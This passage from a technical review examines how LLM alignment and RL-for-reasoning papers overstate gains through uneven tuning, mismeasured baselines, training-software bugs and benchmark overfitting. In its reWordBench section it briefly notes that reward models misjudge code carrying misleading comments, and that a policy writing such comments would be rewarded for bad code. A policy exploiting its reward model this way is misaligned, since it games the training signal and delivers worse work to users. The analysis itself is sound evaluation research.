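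The amount of SFT data also affected how the methods ranked. With 5–10% of UltraChat, every method reached at least 95% of its score with the full dataset. With 3%, ASFT, the worst method in the main table, did better than ORPO and SimPO. Two papers could therefore tune the same methods equally well and still rank them differently because their starting models were trained on different amounts of SFT data.

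### A higher best score or a method that is easier to tune

Most developers can't train a model dozens of times for each method, so they may care more about the score they will get after three attempts than about the best score a method can reach. Ahrabian and colleagues (2024) studied this directly, using about 86,000 GPU-hours.

The researchers trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on prompts from a different dataset and used a reward model to judge the responses. They compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized version of DPO called LN-DPO. At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within 0.05 of one another, and DPO's was 1.6. In a direct comparison, SimPO's response was better than DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and worse on 47.5%. Part of this small lead may come from more tuning, since the researchers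 tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of β for DPO.

The methods differed more when they weren't at their best settings. When the researchers compared runs at the 75th percentile, which are better than three quarters of a method's runs, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts. Many DPO runs had learned almost nothing beyond the SFT model. The average SimPO and LN-DPO runs were better than the average DPO run, so a developer with a small tuning budget had a better chance of a good result with either of them.

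An invented example shows how the better method can depend on the budget. Suppose each method has five possible settings. Method A's would score 28, 24, 22, 20 and 16, while method B's would score 26.5, 26, 25, 24 and 23.5. A developer picks k settings at random and keeps the best. If the N possible scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the expected result is:

$$E[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, x_{(i)}$$

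Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score, and the fraction is the probability that it turns out to be the best one picked, which happens when the other k − 1 picks all come from the i − 1 scores below it. For the two invented methods:

| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 26.5 |

A paper that searched all five settings could truthfully report that A beats B by 1.5 points, but a developer who can make only two attempts should still choose B.

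As with method A, ORPO's first place in the main table depends on its single best setting. That setting scored 28.3 on AlpacaEval, but ORPO's second- and third-best settings averaged 24.4, compared with 25.8 for DPO's. Ranking the pairwise methods by their best three settings moves ORPO from first to last.

A paper can therefore make an honest case for a new method even if tuned DPO matches its best score, but it has to claim that the method gives good results with less tuning. A single best score for each method can't support that claim. The paper would need to report results from many settings or include a table like the one above.

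How easy a method seems to tune also depends on the range of settings tried. The 2024 study tried β values for DPO from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that lower values generally did better, though less reliably. In the four Llama and Mistral setups of Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best β was between 0.003 and 0.05, so a search that includes 0.3 and 0.5 will contain many bad DPO runs. The 2024 range is defensible because its values came from earlier papers and a developer would probably have started with them, but a narrower range around the good values would have made DPO look easier to tune. The newer study found that methods which refer to the starting model, as DPO does, were generally more stable across settings than those which don't. The two studies used different models, data and ranges, and it is still unclear whether DPO is hard to tune.

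### Adding a simple baseline

Tuning the baselines equally doesn't help if the most informative one is missing. SimPO makes several changes to DPO: it divides a response's log-probability by its length, drops the comparison with the starting model, and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. If a paper compares SimPO only with DPO, readers can't tell which change produced the gain.

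LN-DPO fills the gap because it is ordinary DPO with the division by length added. Ahrabian and colleagues, who call it "embarrassingly simple", report each method's best results relative to DPO's:

| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| Drift from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

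The percentages are relative, so SimPO's 5.0% is a gain of about 3 points and LN-DPO's 2.1% is about 1.3. Length normalization accounts for more than two thirds of SimPO's reduction in length but less than half of its gain in win rate. SimPO's other changes seem to raise the win rate further, although its larger hyperparameter search may also have contributed.

The SimPO paper added a similar length-normalized DPO baseline to its experiments in a July 2024 update, while the Phi-3 study was under way. Later papers that compare only plain DPO and SimPO lose the information this baseline provides.

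Simpler methods don't always do well. ASFT, which just classifies each response as good or bad, has the simplest loss of the eight methods compared above, and it came last on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A simple baseline is worth including because nobody knows beforehand how much of the gain it will reproduce.

### When the gain comes from the base model

A reward model built on a better base model keeps its advantage even when all the models are tuned equally. In 2025, Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters as base models, training each on the same preference data and trying ten learning rates for each. They chose the final version by its accuracy on separate validation data rather than on RewardBench, so the choice didn't inflate the benchmark scores.

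They trained each model in two ways. One was the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The other was regression, in which the model learns to predict human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and a weighted sum of the predictions serves as the reward. They then sorted the models into three size groups and compared the best in each group with the Llama 3.1 or 3.2 model, the default choice at the time:

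| Training | Size group | Llama | Best alternative | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Under 3 billion | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 | 26% |
| Bradley-Terry | 3–6 billion | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 13.6 | 24% |
| Bradley-Terry | Over 6 billion | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 7.4 | 11% |
| Regression | Under 3 billion | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 | 16% |
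| Regression | 3–6 billion | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 3.1 | 4% |
| Regression | Over 6 billion | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 | 6% |

The paper describes its gains of 3% to 14% as relative, but these figures match the full results only if they are in points. The relative gains are 4% to 26%. The 15.5% gain from supervised fine-tuning, mentioned earlier, is relative, so readers have to recalculate each percentage from the scores.

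The Gemma model with the largest gain also has about twice as many parameters as the Llama model it beat, but size is not the main reason for the gap. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is much closer in size to that Llama model and still beat it by 11.0 points, and the two models in the second row are almost exactly the same size.

With differences like these, a change to Bradley-Terry training that has no effect could appear to add 7.4 points if a team tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B and compared the result with an older reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

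More often the new method does help, and the base model adds to the apparent gain. Comparing two base models and two training methods separates the effects:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Regression | Gain from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 83.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 88.1 | 15.8 |
| Gain from Gemma | 3.6 | 4.9 | |

A paper that compared regression on Gemma with Bradley-Terry on Llama would report a gain of 19.4 points, of which about 15 come from switching to regression. Some of those 15 points are due to the data rather than the training method, because the ratings contain more information than a choice between two responses.

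The effect of a base model changes with the training method, so it can't be measured once and subtracted from every later comparison. Qwen 2.5 3B beat the Llama model of the same size by 13.6 points with Bradley-Terry training but by only 3.1 with regression. The researchers found Bradley-Terry training much less stable, and several of its scores were not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the larger gap probably comes from training that went badly rather than from a worse base model. More data may also narrow the gap. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, which used larger preference datasets and a different benchmark, the best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were half a point apart.

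The choice of base model can reverse a conclusion about the training method. Regression did better than Bradley-Terry on 37 of the 40 models, but on Phi-3-small it scored 72.4 and Bradley-Terry scored 74.1. A team that tuned both methods equally but tested only Phi-3-small would have concluded that regression was slightly worse.

Matching the model's name and size may not be enough either. Ahrabian and colleagues used regression on the same three stages of Tulu 3 8B that Malik and colleagues compared, and scores fell from 84.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found no such decline on RewardBench 2, so these differences may not hold for other data or benchmarks. But a paper that describes both its reward models as "based on Tulu 3 8B" could be comparing versions that are 4 points apart even without the new method.

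## Published reinforcement-learning gains checked against correctly measured baselines

Several prominent 2025 papers on reinforcement learning reported a score for their starting model that was about 15 points or more below what another team measured for the same model. The starting model is the most important baseline for judging a gain from reinforcement learning. Its score should be easy to get right, because the model needs no further training and anyone can usually download and test it.

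These papers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program, rather than a learned preference model, assigns the reward, which is 1 if the policy's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Some of the papers replace this check with another signal, such as the policy's own confidence. Most of the training problems are mathematical. The usual algorithm is GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

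In reinforcement-learning papers on mathematics, as in alignment papers, the starting model's score depends on the prompt and on how the software samples and parses responses. A mismeasured baseline is easier to catch in mathematics because the problems have known answers and many teams test the same few models on them. If an alignment paper tests its starting model with a poor prompt, that model's win rate will also be too low, but there may be no other score to compare it with.

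### The audit of seven papers

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with either the official score from Qwen, which develops many of the models, or the score from a standard evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*, so its scores aren't a fully independent check.

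The audit concluded that most of the papers had badly underreported the starting score, which left the size of the improvement unclear. In quite a few cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. Several settings can lower a starting model's score without changing what it knows:

- **Answer format:** The scoring program looks for the answer in a certain place and misses correct answers written elsewhere.
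- **Examples in the prompt:** A few solved problems (a few-shot prompt) show the model how to present its answer. Without them (a zero-shot prompt), an untrained model often presents it differently.
- **Temperature:** This number sets how random the model's choice of words is, and an unsuitable value can lower accuracy.
- **Length limit:** The software cuts off long responses before they reach an answer.

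Reinforcement learning alone can correct a model's answer format, because a response that the grading program can't read earns no reward. The trained model then scores higher even if it solves no more problems.

According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the audit, the paper *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* tested its starting model on school mathematics with an answer format the model couldn't follow. With the common format, the starting model beat the trained one. INTUITOR, another method that rewards confidence, ended no higher than its starting model's official few-shot score. The summary isn't fully reliable, though. It attributes the low baseline in a paper on training with a single example to a temperature of about 0.1, but the paper's revised version lists a temperature of 0 for that test.

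Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a zero-shot result with a few-shot baseline isn't quite fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. A more serious limitation is that the audit compared published scores and didn't rerun the models. A better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too, leaving the gain as large as reported.

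### One paper's gain, recalculated

The first paper in the audit is a good test case because it made the most surprising claim. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. One version gave each response a reward at random, with a 50% chance. Another rewarded any response that put something in a box, the LaTeX command that marks a final answer. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and every reward improved on that. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model, which gives a second way to calculate the gains:

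| What earned a reward | Reported gain (points) | Final score | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| The correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Chance | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Anything in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

Using the higher baseline lowers every gain in the table by 14.9 points. This halves the gain from correct answers, removes about 70% of the gain from random rewards and turns the gain from boxes into a small loss. The gain from random rewards was originally 74% of the gain from correct answers, which the paper called "nearly matching", but it is only 46% with the higher baseline. The models trained with random rewards and correct answers still differ by 7.7 points, because that difference doesn't depend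 on the baseline.

The last column assumes that the trained models would score the same under the evaluation that gave 64.3. This is plausible for the models rewarded for correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that different teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and these models scored between 76.5 and 79.4, or 12 to 15 points above the starting model. There is no such check for random rewards.

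The right baseline is also debatable. Two other training papers, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6%, which supports the higher figure. But Qwen's own report lists 55.4% for the model on the full MATH test, even with four examples in the prompt. MATH-500 is a sample of those problems, so 49.4% was low but plausible.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to about 68.8%. That is only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. A sentence suggesting Python raised the score by 15.0 points. The team maintains that its findings hold across several prompts.

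A February 2026 revision of the paper still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points and keeps the disputed baseline. Shao and colleagues now add that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in ability, which is close to the auditors' interpretation.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. That baseline is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three evaluation seeds. In their revised paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some single examples may help mainly by correcting the model's answer format, and that format correction also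 explains a large part of the gain from training on a full dataset.

The paper's main claim doesn't depend on the starting score. In this experiment, training on the one chosen problem worked about as well as training on 1,209 problems that included it, with both trained models scoring 73.6% in the same evaluation.

### The same responses, scored twice

Rescoring both models in the same way avoids the audit's main weakness. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for published pairs of models, each a base model and the version that another team had trained from it with RLVR on mathematics. It tested whether the gains on general multiple-choice questions were real.

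Lyu saved each model's responses and scored them twice, first with programs copied from public code, some of which read only boxed answers, and then with a program that accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. On one question, the base model wrote that the correct answer was B and the trained model put B in a box, so a program that reads only boxed answers would mark only the trained model correct.

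On 500 science questions, the box-only program measured a gain of 30.6 points for this pair, and the second program measured 9.8. The other 20.8 points came from where the models wrote their answers. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the box-only program and 4.0 with the second, and Lyu attributes 82% of the pooled gain to format. Asking for a box in the prompt lowered that share only slightly, to 79%. The share was 77% when language models read the responses in place of the second program.

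These percentages don't apply directly to any published table. Lyu chose the prompts and used some of the box-reading programs on benchmarks their developers hadn't intended them for. A pair of 32-billion-parameter models showed almost no format gain.

The mathematics results also complicate the audit's explanation. On MATH-500 and another mathematics test, the base and trained models both boxed at least 96% of the answers that the second program could read, so scoring only boxed answers produced almost no false gain. Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math's default prompt, which already asks for a box. Yet rewarding boxes alone raised their score by 13.8 points, which suggests that format mattered in their setup. Other settings could account for some of the gap between 49.4 and 64.3, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

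### The score of an untouched model can move by several points

Even a correctly set up evaluation can give a misleading baseline if it is run only once. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on three mathematics tests, with 20 evaluation seeds each. Two of the tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points.

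The paper gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably the full range of scores, because the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers are independent. In the paper's main results table, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a second evaluation of the same model would beat the first by at least 5 points about one time in four. This variation adds to the differences between training seeds described earlier.

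Other evaluation choices had effects of similar size. Scores varied by up to 15 points with the sampling temperature, and the same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points when run on different computers. One model scored 22.2 with one evaluation package and 17.7 with another, while a second model scored 26.6 with both. Each of these four scores is an average over only three seeds, so some of the first model's 4.5-point gap may be due to chance.

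Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one standard setup, with ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, which the new measurements did not reproduce:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
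|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

DeepScaleR is the only model the paper credits with robust gains, but FastCuRL may deserve more credit than the paper gives it. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, a newer test that teams had less chance to tune for. That is about 2.3 times the standard error from the evaluation seeds, yet the paper says FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over significantly to the newer test.

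Reinforcement learning worked better on models that hadn't yet learned to reason at length, with gains of 12 to 15 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But these gains may reflect overfitting. LIMR, one of the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025.

Gains from SFT on written solutions held up better. OpenThinker, trained this way from Qwen's 7B chat model, gained 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalizes better, but OpenThinker learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the policies trained with reinforcement learning learned from their own attempts and often started from a different model. The results are therefore better evidence of which published models improved than of which training method is better. Open Reasoner Zero, trained with reinforcement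 learning alone, scored 15.7 on AIME 2025, more than twice the 7.3 of Qwen's chat model.

### Software faults that lowered a baseline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL) is the standard way to train a reasoning model. In 2025, several teams reported that mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in a single stage, beat the standard method. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the advantage to two bugs in the software that some teams had used for the SFT baseline.

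The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into micro-batches. It calculates a gradient for each micro-batch, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, and adds the gradients together. If the user had chosen to keep part of the calculation in the computer's main memory, DeepSpeed passed on only the first gradient, so the examples in the other micro-batches had no effect on the weights. The fault dates from September 2024.

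A second fault, in OpenRLHF and other packages, affected how the loss was averaged. Suppose one group of responses has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The average over all tokens is 1.9. The faulty software averaged the two group averages and got 1.5, which gave each token in the small group nine times the weight of a token in the large one.

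Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times for each version. These are the average scores on six tests, with the standard deviation between runs:

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss average fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, a separate package | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

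The problem was found by comparison with a separate package. Repeating the faulty training would not have revealed it, because the three runs scored within about a point of each other. The mixed-policy methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the gradient fault lowered only the baseline's score.

Poor baseline settings also inflated the lead reported for SRFT, the mixed-policy method with the highest published mathematics score. The SRFT team trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues reran the baseline, it scored 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones. They write that this cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1, but the 7.6 is based on their own rerun of the weak baseline. The SRFT paper reported 49.7 for that baseline, so the published lead was 6.2 points.

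With the baseline corrected, the ranking looks like this:

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT (published scores) | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT (published scores) | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Prefix-RFT (published scores) | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
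| ReLIFT (rerun once) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY (rerun once) | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

The standard method scores highest in mathematics on both models, although SRFT does better on other subjects. Extra computation doesn't explain the mathematics result, because a shortened version with 50 reinforcement-learning steps instead of 500 still scored 55.6 on the Qwen model and used less computation than either LUFFY or ReLIFT.

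The 3.8-point lead over SRFT is less certain than the small variation between training runs suggests, because the SRFT score comes from another team's evaluation. LUFFY's mathematics score differed by the same amount between teams, with 50.1 reported in its own paper and 46.3 when Limozin and colleagues reran it. The 22.2-point lead on Llama is much harder to explain by such differences, even though three of the published Llama results used a different prompt template.

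Nobody has tested these methods on top of a properly trained SFT model, so the corrected comparison doesn't show that mixing the two kinds of training is useless. The faults also couldn't be confirmed for every paper, because the ReLIFT team hasn't released its exact SFT configuration and the HPT paper doesn't describe its own.

The faults matter for alignment papers because these packages also train reward models and DPO policies. DeepSpeed's fault was in the step that updates the weights, so it could also have weakened a preference-trained baseline that used the same memory setting.

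### A wrong number or a result that doesn't generalize

A paper can also measure its gain correctly but draw too broad a conclusion from it. In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several surprising claims on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using mathematics and several kinds of logic puzzles. They hypothesized that shortcuts work only if the model is already good at the task. They measured that existing ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

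The table gives the change in score, in points, after each kind of training. SynLogic contains logic puzzles that were very hard for both models. Operation contains puzzles about made-up mathematical operations, which both models could often solve given several attempts.

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
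| Correct rewards, full dataset | +30.2 | +41.1 | +6.1 | +20.2 | +15.6 |
| Random rewards | +16.7 | +8.7 | −5.7 | −0.8 | +8.8 |
| One selected example | +24.4 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 0.0 | +8.8 |
| Learning only from wrong answers | +27.9 | 0.0 | +4.4 | −0.8 | +6.8 |
| Majority vote on the test questions | +21.3 | +0.3 | +8.7 | 0.0 | +23.2 |

Only correct rewards helped in every column. The shortcuts mostly worked where the model was already capable, but not always. Random rewards added 8.7 points for Qwen on SynLogic, and majority voting helped Llama in mathematics, which the paper counts as one of Llama's weak areas.

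The pattern also bears on a dispute about why random rewards seem to work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open and sets out three explanations:

- **The training algorithm:** GRPO limits, or clips, the size of each update, which may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO drifted towards the one that the model already preferred.
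- **Contamination:** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It has probably seen many of them before.
- **Model strength:** A capable model may improve under almost any training, and some models outside the Qwen family have also gained from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues found no sign of contamination in the Operation puzzles, yet random rewards raised both models' scores there. This suggests that the effect doesn't require contamination, but contamination could still be a cause of the gains on MATH-500.

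The study has its own baseline problem, however. It reports a starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. From the higher baseline, training with correct rewards would have raised the score by 6.4 points instead of 30.2, and training with random rewards would have lowered it by 7.1. These corrected figures are rough, because the trained models might also have scored higher under Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation.

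The claim that random rewards help Qwen but not Llama in mathematics depends on a doubtful starting score for Qwen. Without the starting scores, the two models look similar, with correct rewards beating random ones by 13.5 points on Qwen and 11.8 on Llama. Settling the matter would require scoring the same Qwen model before and after training with an evaluation that measures both correctly, rather than testing more models.

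The claim that one example is nearly enough is more reliable because it compares two trained models. On MATH-500, Qwen scored 65.2 after training on one example and 71.0 after training on the full dataset. On SynLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, the scores were 0.8 and 42.6. Correcting the starting score would not close that gap, so the claim can be right for mathematics and still be poor advice for training on logic puzzles.

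## Whether a benchmark gain carries over to use

Even if a reward model's 2-point gain survives repeated training, equal tuning and a correctly measured baseline, it can fail to matter in practice. The model may have improved only on the benchmark's own items, for instance by learning a formatting habit that gives away the right answers there. Or it may judge responses better in general and still not train a better policy. Different tests tell these cases apart:

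| Explanation of the gain | Repeated training runs | New or reworded test items | Policy trained with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gain disappears | Not worth testing | Not worth testing |
| Real, but confined to the benchmark | Gain remains | Gain disappears | No better |
| Real, but no help in training | Gain remains | Gain remains | No better |

### The same questions in different words

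Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes add irrelevant text, and others imitate typing errors or have a language model paraphrase the prompt and both responses. The harshest target one subject, for example by writing "# bad" after every line of correct code and "# good" after every line of buggy code. The team tested ten leading public reward models and GPT-4o. These are the accuracies of three of them before and after six of the changes:

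| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Twitter handle added | 92 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 84 → 82 |
| Extra letter in 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 88 → 80 | 85 → 82 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 85 → 79 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 85 → 76 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 79 → 59 |
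| Misleading comments (Python code) | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 69 |

The paraphrase row is the most useful one for interpreting a results table. The Skywork model led InternLM2 by about 3 points on the original wording but trailed it by about 5 on the paraphrases. Of the seven ordinary reward models, the one that scored best on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Flawed paraphrases may explain some of the drop, because the language model that wrote them could have blurred the difference between two responses, and the team checked only a small sample by hand.

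Misleading comments are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, but in training, a policy that happened to write them would receive a high reward for bad code.

The mathematics row shows a flaw in the benchmark. In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct response puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can score well by preferring boxes. A preference for boxed answers could come from ordinary mathematical text rather than from overfitting to RewardBench, since GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, also lost 20 points.

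Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. It scored 1.7 to 5.7 points lower than a standard model on the four sections of the original RewardBench, but lost less accuracy when the wording changed. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, language model judges preferred the more robust model's picks. The advantage was small when the team compared only responses of nearly equal length. The robust model then won 47% to 58% of the time in six comparisons of 100 to 250 responses each, where chance alone would move a result by 3 to 5 points. It did no worse than the standard model in use, despite its clearly lower benchmark scores.

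### Signs of overfitting to RewardBench

Malik and colleagues found a different sign of overfitting when they compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The two scores correlated closely for the team's own reward models, but less closely for other developers' models. The team suggests this may be "metric capture", meaning that developers had worked towards a high score on the first benchmark and gained less on the second.

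The comparison is suggestive at best. Other developers' models differ more in design and training data, so their scores on the two benchmarks would probably agree less in any case. The team also trained some of its own models on reversed preferences, and including very bad models makes any two benchmarks look more consistent. Among 17 of the team's models, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.97 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Without the three trained on reversed preferences, it falls to about 0.90.

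Contamination could produce the same pattern. RewardBench reused prompts from existing evaluations, so a developer who trains on public preference data could unknowingly include some of those prompts. A weak correlation or a drop after rewording doesn't prove contamination, because a model can learn patterns in a benchmark from similar data. Proving it requires searching the training data for the benchmark's text.

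RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using mostly unreleased prompts and checking them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The check also makes its downstream tests more convincing, because a benchmark that shares prompts with the test it is supposed to predict will agree with it for that reason alone.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

In their first downstream test, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt, and the team graded the picks. The average grade correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality scores predicted the results best.

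A small lead can be uninformative even when the correlation across 113 models of very different quality is high. The paper gives individual results for 17 models. Among the 14 that weren't trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is 0.66, and a fitted line rises by 0.24 points for every point on RewardBench 2. A 2-point lead therefore predicts a gain of about half a point, but individual models typically fall almost 2 points above or below the line. With that much scatter, the higher-scoring of two models 2 points apart would pick better responses in only about 57% of such pairs.

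Using Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate the responses also made differences between reward models easier to see. The team tried stronger models, but too many of their 16 responses were already correct, so it mattered little which one a reward model picked. A developer with a strong policy would probably benefit less from a better reward model on tasks like these.

The results for seven models trained with the same learning rate for one pass over the data show how a large benchmark gain can fail to carry over. The last column gives the score of a policy trained with PPO using the reward model.

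| Base model | Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 78.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 78.7 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 87.1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 85.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 89.3 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 88.9 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
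| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 88.6 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

Replacing the Tulu data with the Skywork data raised the RewardBench score by more than 8 points and the RewardBench 2 score by about 6. These gains are much too large to be noise, but the best-of-16 result fell by about 4.

Differences between the domain scores may explain this result. Of the best Tulu-based models trained on each dataset, the one trained on Skywork data scored 22.4 points higher on Focus and 6.9 higher on Safety, but 11.4 lower on Factuality. The headline score counts all three equally, but none of the seven evaluations directly tests safety or staying on topic. A developer who cares about those qualities might reasonably prefer the Skywork model, but the headline gain is a poor guide for anyone who wants more correct answers.

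### Training a policy with PPO

The PPO results are less favourable to the benchmark. The 17 policies described earlier, each scored at its best checkpoint, all started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1. Two of the results show how badly the benchmark can mislead:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on Tulu data for three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
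| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on both datasets for one pass | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

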